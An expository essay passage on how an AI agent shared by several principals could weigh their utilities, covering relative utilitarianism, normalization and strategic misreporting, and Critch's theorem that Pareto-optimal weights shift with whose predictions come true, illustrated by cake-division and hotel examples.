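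When only two options are available, the menu version gives each person who isn't indifferent a utility of 1 for one option and 0 for the other, so adding up utilities amounts to counting votes. For A and B, M ties with X and with Z in pairwise choices, although it wins easily when all three are available. With three principals, a series of pairwise choices can form a cycle, as majority votes sometimes do. Peitler and Schlag therefore recommend scaling to all possible options for policymakers, who often decide on one proposal at a time. They recommend the menu version for bargaining, where they think options that people would never accept should have no influence.

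### Other routes to the same sum

Dhillon and Mertens had already derived the version scaled to all possible options. They argued that any meaningful comparison between people must violate Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the only evidence that someone strongly prefers one option to another is how they compare both with other options.

Dhillon and Mertens replaced Arrow's condition with a weaker one than Peitler and Schlag's. It covers only *redundant* options, those for which a single lottery over the other options is as good for everybody. The even split N is redundant because both principals find it as good as a coin toss between X and Z. M is not redundant, because A and B would need different lotteries to match it. Since their condition covers so few options, Dhillon and Mertens also needed an intricate continuity condition. Börgers and Choo note that without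 it, a person's weight could depend on how many others share that person's preferences.

Harsanyi's theorem lets an agent give someone a tiny weight for having bad taste, or a large one for having unusual preferences that need protection. Börgers and Choo add conditions to their derivation that exclude both. They rule out special protection for unusual preferences by requiring that the rate of exchange between two people depend only on those two people's preferences. They rule out penalties for bad taste by requiring that the rate stay the same when people change their minds about redundant options.

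Segal (2000) took a different approach in *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad*, which is about how to divide a society's resources. Its key axiom is that giving everything to one person is equally bad whoever that person is. It follows that each person's weight is one divided by the most utility that person could get from the resources. In the running example, X and Z are the two dictatorships. If A's utility for X is 10 and B's for Z is 1, the weights are 0.1 and 1, and the agent goes back to choosing M. Multiplying someone's utilities by a positive constant doesn't change the choice, because their weight is divided by the same constant.

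Each of these conditions determines how people's stakes compare, though none explicitly refers to stakes. Peitler and Schlag's anonymity condition lets two people swap preferences, whereas d'Aspremont and Mongin's lets them swap utility numbers that are already in a common unit. Suppose B will lose a livelihood under X, while A will merely be bored under Z. If their preferences over gambles mirror each other, swapping them does not capture this difference, and a rule that depends only on preferences must treat the two losses as equal.

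Karni and Weymark (2024) state this assumption openly in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*. They measure the strength of a person's preference by the change in the probability of that person's best outcome that would matter just as much to them. Their impartiality axiom requires the agent to be indifferent when two people have opposing preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. With Harsanyi's premises and a condition that keeps the weights unique, this axiom yields relative utilitarianism. They say that their measure treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they are not, and they quote the economist Lionel Robbins, who thought this postulate rested "upon ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration".

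All of these theorems seem best read as showing what follows from treating everyone's range as equal. The parties can still ask whether their ranges *are* equal in any sense they care about.

### An outcome nobody wants

The main practical weakness of the 0-to-1 scale is that it depends on the worst outcome on the list, even if no one would ever choose it. Suppose the robot has another option, D, which is to flood B's study. A finds D exactly as bad as Z, while D is worth −9 to B on the old scale. B's utilities now run from −9 to 1, so to rescale them to 0-to-1, we add 9 and divide by 10.

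| Option | A | B, old scale | B, new scale | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| M | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.96 | 1.66 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | −9 | 0 | 0 |

The agent switches from M to X. Both principals prefer X and M to D, and neither has changed their mind about X, M or Z. But B's utility difference between X and M has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.06, which has the same effect as multiplying A's utilities by ten. The flood only has to be worse than −1 for B to make the agent choose X.

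B loses influence over the housework because the robot could do B more harm. An owner who noticed this could propose options that are dreadful for the other owner, without intending to use them.

Peitler and Schlag's conditions don't prevent the switch, because D is not comparable to the other options, since no lottery over X, M and Z is as bad for B as the flood. If the parties scale utilities to the options on the menu, they can get M back by removing D. If they scale to everything possible, D counts even when the robot cannot cause a flood, and the parties have to argue about what is possible. Equalizing variance doesn't prevent the switch either. With D on the menu, it makes B's unit about nine and a half times smaller relative to A's, and the agent again chooses X.

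The example of the children and the toys shows why one might still want terrible outcomes on the list. Adding each child's death made one toy look as trivial as it is, but every child had a matching disaster, unlike the robot's owners. If the robot could also do something worth −9 to A and 0 to B, both owners' scales would shrink tenfold and M would win again. Relative utilitarianism therefore works best when the list contains comparable extremes for everyone, but judging whether it does already requires some way of comparing people.

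We could instead measure each person's range only across the Pareto frontier, as the index in *Quantifying Inefficiency* does. D is worse than X for both owners, so it is excluded and the agent chooses M again. This fails if A enjoys the flood even slightly, on top of having everything else A's way. The flood is then A's favorite option, so it is on the frontier and the agent goes back to choosing X.

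Another repair, which Peitler and Schlag adopt for bargaining, is to keep only options that leave nobody worse off than they would be without an agreement. This would normally exclude the flood, but it makes the scale depend on what each party could do alone. The simplest repair may be for the owners to agree on the outcomes that define the scale before they know which tasks they will disagree about.

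### Utility monsters and false reports

A 0-to-1 scale limits the influence of utility monsters, because no principal can add more than 1 to the total, however large their gains. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) makes the related practical point that normalizing stops people from outweighing others by reporting extremely high utilities.

The same limit applies to people whose needs are greater. If one company depends on a shared agent for survival and another uses it to tidy its archive, both have a range of 1. A principal who cares only slightly about the outcome also gets the full range, unless it is completely indifferent. Whether this is a fault depends on what the scale is for. Companies negotiating at arm's length may be glad not to have to prove how much they need something, but a hospital deciding between patients could hardly accept a scale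 that ignores the size of their needs.

Normalizing also doesn't stop people from lying about options between their best and worst. Suppose we replace the flood with the policy that does everything A's way but wakes B at five. This policy is worth 1 to A and −0.2 to B, so on B's new scale X is worth about 0.17 and M about 0.67. If both report honestly, M beats X by 1.37 to 1.17. If A claims that M is worth only 0.4, M's total falls to 1.07 and the agent chooses X, which gives A 1 instead of 0.7.

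Both owners can lose if they both lie. Suppose only X, M and Z are available and each owner calls M worthless. X and Z then tie, and if the robot tosses a coin between them, A's expected utility is 0.5 instead of 0.7, and B's is 0.5 instead of 0.6.

According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post on how to normalize utilities, any normalization that leads to Pareto-optimal choices will sometimes reward lying, unless it makes one person a dictator. Strategic lying can still lead to a fairly even division, though, at least when the parties are dividing goods like computing time. In *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, Sobel studied people who divide several goods by relative utilitarianism and may report any utility function they like, as long as more is always better and additional amounts never become more valuable. The allocations that a market would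 produce if everyone started with equal income are equilibrium outcomes, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own report. Under some conditions, they are the only equilibrium outcomes in which people don't randomize their reports.

### Averaging opinions about heart transplants

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) shows how a technical step can set the weights. The researchers asked 26 people from academic communities to compare imaginary results of a system for allocating donor hearts. Each person compared about 40 pairs, which differed on six objectives, such as the years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list, and transplant rates for disadvantaged patients. The researchers then used an algorithm to infer from the answers how much each person cared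 about each objective.

That gives six numbers per person, and multiplying all six by ten would describe the same preferences, so Zilberstein and colleagues had to choose a scale before averaging across people. They scaled each person's six numbers so that their squares sum to one. They note in an appendix that averaging requires some common scale, and that making the numbers themselves sum to one would also have worked.

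Scaling each list to Euclidean length one, rather than to sum to one, gives more influence to people who care about many objectives and less to people who care about only one. Suppose one respondent cares only about years of life gained and another cares equally about all six objectives. If each list sums to one, the first has a single 1 and five zeros, the second has six entries of 0.167, and their average puts 58% of its total on years of life. If each list has length one, the second respondent's entries rise to 0.408, and the average puts only 41% of its total on years of life.

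Zilberstein and colleagues first put each objective on a scale from 0 to 1, so making each person's list sum to one would be relative utilitarianism across every imaginable combination of results. Giving each list length one instead equalizes the highest score each person could give to any of the study's imaginary results, which also had length one. Either choice is defensible, but they reflect different views about what should be equal among the 26 people.

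The study's main finding probably doesn't depend on the scale. In simulations, a policy optimized for the average preferences gained 10.10 years of life per donor, compared with 4.53 under the current US rules. It also did better on every other objective except the distance that hearts travel, so it would score higher under almost any weights. The scale matters more in the comparison with a simpler policy that always picks the patient expected to gain the most years. That policy gained 10.21 years per donor, but gave transplants to 60.8% of socioeconomically disadvantaged patients, compared with 66.2% under the optimized policy. A respondent who cared only about years of life would prefer the simpler policy, and the choice of length one gave that respondent less influence.

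## How differing beliefs change the weights

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to outcomes, but the owners of a shared agent often won't. Critch, and later Critch and Russell, used a small example to show that when two owners' beliefs differ, an agent can do better for both, as each owner judges it, if the weight it gives each owner depends on whose predictions come true.

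Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. It can give the whole cake to Alice, give it all to Bob, or cut it in half. Each owner assigns a utility of 0 to no cake, 20 to half and 30 to all of it. Neither cares about the cake's color, but they disagree about which color the robot will see. Alice assigns a probability of 90% to red and 10% to green, while Bob assigns 10% to red and 90% to green.

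Splitting the cake is worth 20 to Alice and 20 to Bob. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, Alice, who is 90% sure it is red, expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Bob is 90% sure it is green, so he also expects 27. Both prefer this policy to splitting, although one of them is certain to end up with nothing.

The extra 7 can determine whether they share a robot. If each could get 22 without sharing, they would turn down an even split and accept the bet. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Critch gave roughly this reason for caring about Pareto optimality. A plan that wastes possible gains is more likely to leave somebody worse off than walking away would.

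### Why fixed weights cannot produce the bet

Suppose the robot looks at the cake and then maximizes a weighted sum of the owners' expected utilities, with a weight of *r* on Alice and 1 − *r* on Bob whatever the color. Giving everything to Alice scores 30*r*, splitting scores 20, and giving everything to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*). There are only a few cases:

- If *r* is below 1/3, Bob always gets the whole cake and Alice expects 0.
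- If *r* is exactly 1/3, splitting ties with giving everything to Bob. Alice never gets more than half, so she expects at most 20.
- If *r* is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits the cake and each owner expects 20.
- If *r* is 2/3 or more, the first two cases apply with the names exchanged, and Bob expects at most 20.

Under every fixed weight, then, either Alice or Bob expects 20 or less, instead of the 27 each expects from the bet. The ties need checking because a robot could use the cake's color to break them. With *r* at 1/3, it could split a red cake and give Bob all of a green one. Alice would expect 18 from that policy and Bob would expect 29. The policy is Pareto optimal, but it differs from the bet.

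All this may seem to contradict Critch's earlier result, that every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum with fixed weights. The difference is in the timing. Those weights apply to *ex ante* expected utilities, the ones the owners calculate before the robot sees anything. If Alice's weight is *w*, the ex ante sum is

*w* × (0.9 × Alice's utility if red + 0.1 × Alice's utility if green) + (1 − *w*) × (0.1 × Bob's utility if red + 0.9 × Bob's utility if green).

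The robot's choice about a red cake affects only the two "if red" terms, which have factors of 0.9*w* for Alice and 0.1(1 − *w*) for Bob. So a robot carrying out the best ex ante plan must multiply the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by nine if it sees red, and divide it by nine if it sees green. Bob's utility in the red case gets little weight because he thought red unlikely, so he gave up little, in his own estimate, by agreeing to lose in that case.

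If the weights start equal, Alice's weight after red is 0.9. Giving her the whole cake then scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3.

### The general rule

Most agents act many times, and their actions affect what they see next. To cover such cases, Critch describes each principal's outlook as a complete decision problem, known technically as a partially observable Markov decision process. It specifies:

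- the states the world can be in, and how likely each is at the start;
- how the agent's actions change the state;
- what the agent is likely to observe in each state;
- how much the principal values each possible history of states.

The principals' problems must have the same available actions, possible observations and number of steps, so that any policy for one is also a policy for the other. They can differ in everything else, including what the states are.

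Take any *starting weights*, *w* for Alice and 1 − *w* for Bob. These are the factors on the principals' utilities when they agree on the policy. Imagine a coin that the agent never sees, which lands on Alice's side with probability *w*. If it lands on Alice's side, the world works as Alice believes and the agent's score is Alice's utility. If it lands on Bob's side, the world works as Bob believes and the score is Bob's utility.

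Before the agent starts, its expected score in this imaginary problem is *w* times Alice's expected utility plus (1 − *w*) times Bob's. The best policies for the imaginary problem are therefore exactly the ones that maximize this ex ante weighted sum, so the standard theory for a single decision problem also answers the question about two principals.

Under Richard Bellman's principle of optimality, a plan is best overall if, after every history that could occur, the rest of the plan is best given what the agent has seen. One can find such a plan by starting with the last step and working backward, which is why Critch calls the result a recursion.

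What the agent has seen also tells it something about the coin. If Alice's prior made the observations likely and Bob's made them unlikely, the coin probably landed on Alice's side. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it did is

Alice's current weight = *w* × *P*(Alice) / [*w* × *P*(Alice) + (1 − *w*) × *P*(Bob)],

where *P*(Alice) is the probability that Alice's prior gave to everything the agent has observed, taking its actions as given, and *P*(Bob) is the same for Bob. (Because the actions are taken as given, nobody gains weight by predicting what the agent will do.) A principal's *current weight* is thus proportional to the starting weight times the probability the principal gave to the observations.

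At each step, the agent chooses the action that maximizes

Alice's current weight × Alice's expected utility + Bob's current weight × Bob's expected utility,

where each expected utility takes account of the observations so far and of what the agent will do later under the same rule.

Each step of the argument works in both directions, so a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it follows this rule for some starting weights. This holds exactly under Critch's looser definition of Pareto optimality. Under the stricter definition that Critch and Russell use, a starting weight of zero also requires a rule for breaking ties. The same argument covers three principals if a three-way random draw replaces the coin flip.

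In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell give a shorter version of the proof and test such an agent in a simulated grid world. The agent changes destination as the evidence comes to favor one principal's beliefs.

Critch suggested to Filan that no one had proved the theorem before 2017 because people who study sequential decisions rarely work with people who study disagreement. Economists had come close, though. Beker and Espino (2007), in *The Dynamics of Efficient Asset Trading with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, considered a planner dividing consumption over time among investors with different priors. The planner needs to know only the current state, the investors' current beliefs, and the ratio of the probabilities that their priors gave to what has happened.

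QuantEcon's lecture *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, which builds on Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), likewise treats the changing weight as the belief of an imaginary Bayesian who is unsure which trader's model is right. Critch's theorem extends the idea to agents that can change their surroundings and to principals who care about more than consumption.

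### Whose beliefs the agent uses

The rule requires the agent to judge Alice's gains by Alice's beliefs and Bob's gains by Bob's. If a robot instead averaged the owners' probabilities into a single estimate, it would treat red and green as equally likely and value the bet at only 15 for each owner. It would then prefer to split the cake, which leaves both owners worse off by their own beliefs.

The requirement can have stranger results. Suppose the robot can bring Bob one of two closed boxes. Bob is 80% sure that the left one contains chocolate, Alice is 80% sure that the right one does, and Alice doesn't care whether Bob gets any. The left box is better for Bob by his beliefs and no worse for Alice by hers, so the robot should bring the left one, even if Alice has been the better forecaster all week. Her record gives her own wishes more weight, but the robot should still use Bob's beliefs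 to judge which box is better for Bob.

The agent uses the probabilities that Bob's prior implies given everything the agent has observed. For example, if it has seen a chocolate wrapper beside the right-hand box, it updates Bob's prior on that evidence.

When the principals have the same beliefs and differ only in their utility functions, the rule reduces to Harsanyi's. They always assign the same probability to the observations, so that probability cancels out of the formula and the weights stay at their starting values. Both expected utilities also use the same probabilities, so the agent can maximize the expected value of a single weighted sum of the two utility functions, with fixed weights.

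Differing beliefs change the weights only if the principals gave different probabilities to something the agent observes. Two owners may disagree completely about whether there is an afterlife, but their weights stay the same if everything the robot sees is equally likely on both views.

### The starting weights stay open

The theorem determines how weights change but not where they begin. In the cake example, each choice of starting weight leads to one of five policies:

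| Alice's starting weight | Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/19 | Bob | Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 1/19 to 2/11 | Split | Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 2/11 to 9/11 | Alice | Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 9/11 to 18/19 | Alice | Split | 29 | 18 |
| Above 18/19 | Alice | Alice | 30 | 0 |

The limits come from the fixed-weight cases above, in which the robot gives Alice the whole cake once her weight passes 2/3, which is twice Bob's. After red, the ratio of her current weight to Bob's is 0.9*w* to 0.1(1 − *w*), which exceeds 2 to 1 when *w* is above 2/11, or about 0.18. By symmetry, Bob gets the whole of a green cake when *w* is below 9/11, or about 0.82. The robot therefore does the same thing whether Alice's starting weight is 0.3 or 0.7.

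If Alice starts with a weight of 0.9, she still gets all of a red cake, but after green her weight falls to 0.5 and the robot splits the cake. By their own beliefs, Alice expects a utility of 29 and Bob expects 18. If her weight stayed at 0.9 whatever the color, she would always get the whole cake, and they would expect 30 and 0. Letting the weights change therefore lowers Alice's expected utility by 1 and raises Bob's by 18, so the rule can help the party with less power as well as the better forecaster.

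The jumps occur because there are only three ways to divide the cake. In QuantEcon's model, traders can divide consumption in any proportion and each trader's utility is the logarithm of their consumption, so a trader with a current weight of 0.9 gets 90% of what is available.

The effect of the starting weights also depends on the units of utility. If Alice multiplies her utilities by ten, equal starting weights amount to a weight of 10/11 for her on the old scale, and the robot follows the policy that gives her 29 and Bob 18. The factor that comes from beliefs doesn't have this problem, because everyone's probabilities run from 0 to 1.

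In a market, what each trader owns determines the starting weights. QuantEcon works through a case in which two traders' incomes always sum to one. The first trader expects to receive half the total on average, while the second expects the first to receive 5/7. The first trader's starting weight is 10/17, or about 0.59, because the second trader's higher estimate raises the price of claims on the first trader's income. No market prices Alice's and Bob's claims to the robot, so they must find the starting weights some other way.

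### What the owners must know about each other

Critch and Russell assume that the principals have a standing disagreement and that their priors are *common knowledge*, meaning each principal knows what the other believes, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

Two people who start from different priors can disagree even when their opinions are common knowledge. The economist Robert Aumann proved that if they share a prior and their current opinions are common knowledge, those opinions must be equal. When Filan raised this theorem, Critch replied that real people don't share a prior, since they differ in their genes, upbringing and culture.

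Critch also doubted that people who disagree ever have full common knowledge of the disagreement. Two people may argue about whether a loss of privacy will distress the public without noticing that they mean different things by "distress". In Critch's experience, a longer conversation always reveals some confusion or difference in information. This reply weakens the objection from Aumann's theorem, but it also weakens the case for applying Critch's own theorem, which requires the same common knowledge.

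The agreement can change if Alice and Bob give each other's opinions a little more weight. Suppose Alice settles on the average of her original 90% for red and whatever Bob ends up believing, and Bob settles on the average of his original 10% and whatever Alice ends up believing. Their only stable opinions are then about 63% for Alice and 37% for Bob. The bet is now worth 19 to each of them, so they prefer to split the cake, which is worth 20 to each. With these utilities and symmetrical beliefs, the bet is better than splitting only if each owner is more than two-thirds sure of being right.

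Critch suggests a procedure of this kind, in which each party states how its beliefs would depend on the other's and the parties look for a stable pair of beliefs. He notes that several pairs may be stable, with no obvious way to choose among them. The parties could also trade information for weight. If Bob has seen the kitchen and Alice hasn't, she might accept a lower starting weight in return for hearing what he saw.

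People also change their minds just by thinking, but the theorem treats principals as ideal Bayesians, whose beliefs change only when they observe something. If Alice realizes a week after signing that her reasoning about cakes was muddled, the robot will still use the prior she signed with. Critch described this to Filan as a major shortcoming of the framework.

### Keeping the agreement

Once the robot sees a red cake, Bob has lost. Alice has no reason to agree to renegotiate, because any cake for Bob must come from her share. But Bob may be tempted to unplug the robot. If the loser can always force a split, both owners expect only 20, as they would without the bet. So before the robot looks, each owner has a reason to want an agreement that neither can escape.

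Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a losing party may want to end the cooperation, and Critch and Russell say the principals benefit only if they are willing to honor the contract after its bets are settled. QuantEcon's model avoids this problem by including a procedure that forces traders to deliver what they promised. A couple with a household robot could perhaps rely on a court or on goodwill. Two nations sharing a powerful AI system would find enforcement much harder and would have much more to lose.

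### Reporting beliefs honestly

The robot needs to know the owners' priors, and both owners can gain by misreporting them. Suppose their starting weights are equal and Alice, who is still 90% sure of red, claims to be undecided. After red, her current weight is 0.83 and she gets the whole cake. After green, it is 0.36, just enough for a split. She has insured herself against being wrong at Bob's expense. The table shows what Alice and then Bob expect, by their true beliefs:

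| | Bob is honest | Bob reports 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice reports 50% | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

Alice does better by reporting 50% than by telling the truth, whichever of these reports Bob makes, and the same is true for Bob. If both report 50%, they lose the whole benefit of the bet, so they face a prisoner's dilemma.

The table shows that principals' wish to supply accurate models does not remove the problem of cheating. One referee thought it did, in the published NeurIPS reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018). Another raised what seems a stronger objection, doubting that principals would be willing or able to state their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work. Critch had already listed honest reporting among the unsolved problems.

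Some rules do remove the incentive to lie. Suppose the robot will give a red cake to Bob and a green one to Alice unless both owners ask to swap. Both ask, so they get the bet and 27 each, and neither could gain by lying. *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts* (Panda and Pramanik, 2026) describes the general form of this rule, which comes from *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts* (Bahel and Sprumont, 2020).

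However, ensuring honesty limits what a rule can choose. Bahel and Sprumont consider rules that never reward lying about beliefs or tastes, and that choose everyone's favorite plan whenever everyone has the same favorite. If people may have any beliefs and tastes, and every plan is feasible, such a rule must produce some person's favorite outcome whatever happens, so it can never choose a compromise such as splitting the cake.

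Suppose both owners are 90% sure of red. Bob then refuses to swap, so Alice expects 3 and Bob expects 27. A lottery with a 15% chance of splitting the cake and an 85% chance of giving it all to Bob would also give Alice an expected 3, but Bob would expect 28.5. The swap rule is therefore no longer Pareto optimal, though it still encourages honest reports.

Panda and Pramanik add the stricter requirement that people can see that honesty is in their interest without working through what the others might report. In the same general setting, only dictatorship meets this requirement. The result is less discouraging for Alice and Bob because everyone knows that they both want cake, so Alice can easily see that asking for the swap never leaves her worse off than refusing it.

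### Settling bets or learning values

The first of Critch's two ways to understand the changing weights is that the agent settles bets between its principals. Critch and Russell compare it to someone holding the stakes while two friends bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer doesn't affect either friend's plans, but it now determines who should get the money. A Pareto-optimal agent settles a bet of this kind whenever it observes something its principals predicted differently, and there is no further bet that both principals would want and the agent could settle.

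Unlike the two friends, the principals may not realize that they are betting. Critch told Filan that the research was most likely to do harm if somebody simply ran the formula. People would sign up because the agreement looked excellent given their own beliefs, and those who were wrong would suffer badly. He did not present the theorem as a recommendation, and hoped that institutions sharing an AI system would find ways to share information first. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* goes further and questions whether unanimous approval counts for as much when people's beliefs differ.

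The second reading takes the imaginary coin literally. The agent is unsure whether Alice's whole outlook or Bob's is correct, values included, and it treats a red cake as evidence for Alice's. Critch calls this reading "moral realism with Bayesian updating" and finds it a bit unnatural, because the coin makes whoever is right about the facts also right about what is worth pursuing, even though the two have no evident connection and a cake's color doesn't show who ought to eat it.

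Critch suggests that the second reading might still describe how some people experience moral questions. Someone who had absorbed several outlooks and acted on whichever had predicted events best might feel that observing the world had answered a moral question. For Alice and Bob, the first reading is easier to accept because it gives each of them a reason to want the weights to change without requiring either to believe that a good forecaster has better values.

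## How far influence moves over time

The weights usually move by much more than a few percent over the life of the robot, which is too much for Alice and Bob to ignore. Suppose a new cake arrives every day and has a 70% chance of being red, whatever color the earlier ones were. Alice puts the chance of red at 70% and Bob at 50%, and both are certain that they are right.

### The speed of the shift

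After each cake, the robot takes the probability Alice gave to the color it saw, divides it by the probability Bob gave, and multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by the result. A red cake multiplies the ratio by 1.4 (0.7 divided by 0.5) and a green one by 0.6 (0.3 divided by 0.5). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each red cake adds 0.336 to the natural logarithm of the ratio and each green one subtracts 0.511. If 70% of the cakes are red, the logarithm changes by an average of 0.7 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.511, or about 0.082, per cake.

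The same number comes from a standard measure of how far someone's beliefs are from the truth, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. To calculate it, take each possible outcome and compute

true probability × ln(true probability / believed probability),

then add up the results. Alice's divergence is 0, because she is exactly right, and Bob's is 0.082. With independent observations, the logarithm of the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's grows on average by Bob's divergence minus Alice's. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, derive the same formula for the relative wealth of two investors who spread their money over the possible outcomes in proportion to their beliefs.

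A typical run of 100 cakes has 70 red ones, which multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 1.4 seventy times and by 0.6 thirty times. If the weights started equal, Alice's ends up about 3,700 times Bob's. If Bob started with a 9 to 1 advantage, it typically lasts only 27 cakes, and Alice ends up ahead by about 400 to 1.

Individual runs vary a lot. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, Alice leads by about 54 to 1 when 65 of 100 cakes are red, and by about 260,000 to 1 when 75 are. In about one run in twenty, 62 or fewer of the 100 cakes are red, and Bob is still ahead if he started with a 9 to 1 lead.

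When Bob signs, however, he expects about 50 of the cakes to be red, which would put him ahead by about 6,100 to 1. Each owner therefore expects to end up with nearly all the weight.

If both owners are wrong, the one with the smaller divergence gains influence, even if the other's number is closer. Suppose Alice says 0.9 and Bob says 0.5, so each is off by 0.2. Alice's divergence is 0.154, nearly twice Bob's, because every green cake surprises her badly. After a typical run of 100 cakes, Bob is ahead by about 1,300 to 1.

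Small disagreements move the weights very slowly. If Alice is right and Bob says 0.69, a 9 to 1 starting advantage for Bob typically lasts about 9,300 cakes, or more than 25 years. The starting weights therefore matter much more to owners who nearly agree than to those who disagree sharply about something the robot sees every day.

### Leaving room for doubt

Bob loses nearly everything in the first example because he is certain that the chance of a red cake is 0.5. If he were unsure of the chance, he could learn from the cakes. The table shows how far Alice's weight would then exceed his if they started with equal weights and exactly 70% of the cakes were red.

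| Bob's prior | After 100 cakes | After 10,000 cakes |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that the chance is 0.5 | 3,700 to 1 | about 10^357 to 1 |
| Equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely | 9 to 1 | 87 to 1 |

In the second row, Bob gives half his confidence to Alice's view, so he always gives the observations at least half the probability she does, and her weight can never grow to more than twice his. In the last row, Bob soon learns the right answer, but his share of the weight keeps falling slowly because Alice knew it from the start. Easley and colleagues find the same pattern among investors. A Bayesian who considers a short list of possibilities keeps a share of the market if the truth is on the list, while one who considers a continuous range eventually loses that share to an investor who knew the truth.

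Bob would do worst if he gave red a probability of zero, because the first red cake would permanently reduce his weight to zero.

The weights can also respond slowly when the world changes. Suppose Alice leads by 3,700 to 1 after 100 cakes, and then the chance of red falls to 50%. Bob is now right, but he typically needs about 94 more cakes to catch up. Until then the robot favors Alice because of her earlier predictions, even though her current ones are no longer accurate.

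### Patience

Differences in patience shift the weights too. Economists describe patience with a *discount factor*. Someone with a discount factor of 0.99 values a benefit next year at 99% of the same benefit now.

Suppose Alice's annual discount factor is 0.99 and Bob's is 0.95. When they agree on a policy, a benefit 50 years away is worth 0.605 of its full value to Alice and 0.077 to Bob. With equal starting weights, Alice's wishes therefore count about eight times as much as Bob's in year 50. Unlike a shift caused by beliefs, this one is foreseeable to both of them, and the agent compensates Bob by favoring him more in the early years.

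How much influence Bob gets again depends on the scale. A benefit of 1 every year forever is worth a total of 100 to Alice and 20 to Bob. If they rescale both totals to 1, Bob's wishes count five times as much as Alice's in the first year, and hers take about 39 years to count as much as his.

*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it once. In the year they expand, each pays $1 million and earns nothing, and afterwards each earns $6 million a year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3, both much lower than those used earlier. The table gives the present value of each plan in millions of dollars.

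| When the agent expands | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice wants to expand at once and Bob never wants to, but the total is highest if the agent waits two years. Expanding in a given year rather than the next is worth $0.67 million to Alice and costs Bob $1.67 million, in that year's money. The agent should therefore expand once Alice's weight is more than 2.5 times Bob's. Because her discount factor is twice his, the ratio of her weight to his doubles every year, from 1 to 2 to 4, and passes 2.5 after two years.

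To follow this plan, the agent has to count the years. If it worked out the best plan again each year with equal weights, it would always decide to wait two more years and would never expand. An agent that can't count years can do a little better by expanding with a 25% chance each year, for an expected total of $13.67 million.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proves more generally that, under some plausible conditions, no reward that depends only on the current situation can combine the goals of principals with different discount factors.

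Computing the best policy is fairly easy. Bahmani and colleagues prove that after some point the agent should do what the most patient principal wants and consult the others only to break ties. Their algorithm finds this long-run policy and works backward from the point where it takes over. The running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, as long as no two discount factors are extremely close. In their tests with two principals and 30 possible states of the world, the algorithm took about 0.3 seconds when one discount factor was 1.32 times the other, and under 0.02 seconds when it was about four times the other.

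Considering only policies that depend on the current state alone would not make the problem easier. Finding the best such policy is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

All this assumes that the principals have the same beliefs about how the world works. It also takes the starting weights as given, although they hardly matter in the long run. The most patient principal eventually ends up in charge as long as its starting weight is positive, however small.

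### What happens in markets

Markets can reward whoever forecasts best, even though traders don't sign a contract to do so. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley showed that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, only beliefs and discount factors, not risk aversion, determine which consumers survive in the long run and which see their consumption shrink toward zero.

*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) combines the two factors into a *survival index*, which is the logarithm of a trader's discount factor minus the divergence of the trader's beliefs from the truth. When risks are independent from one period to the next, a trader vanishes if any other trader has a higher index.

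Patience can therefore make up for being wrong. Suppose Alice correctly puts the probability at 0.7 but has a discount factor of 0.9, while Bob puts it at 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.99. Over 100 periods, Alice's accuracy typically shifts the ratio in her favor by a factor of about 3,700, but Bob's patience shifts it in his by a factor of about 13,800. Bob ends up ahead by nearly 4 to 1, and his lead keeps growing.

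*Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) gives a counterexample to one of Blume and Easley's more general theorems, which allows for traders who learn. The result for independent risks and fixed beliefs follows directly from the law of large numbers, so it does not depend on that theorem.

When two traders have the same index, luck decides who is ahead at any moment. Suppose half the cakes are red, and Alice puts the chance of red at 0.7 while Bob puts it at 0.3, so they are equally wrong. Neither gains on average, but in nearly half of all runs of 100 cakes, one of them ends up ahead by more than 800 to 1. Blume and Easley find that traders in this position keep swinging between consuming almost everything and almost nothing. Two principals whose agent follows the Pareto-optimal rule could see the same swings, and whoever was ahead might easily mistake luck for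 skill.

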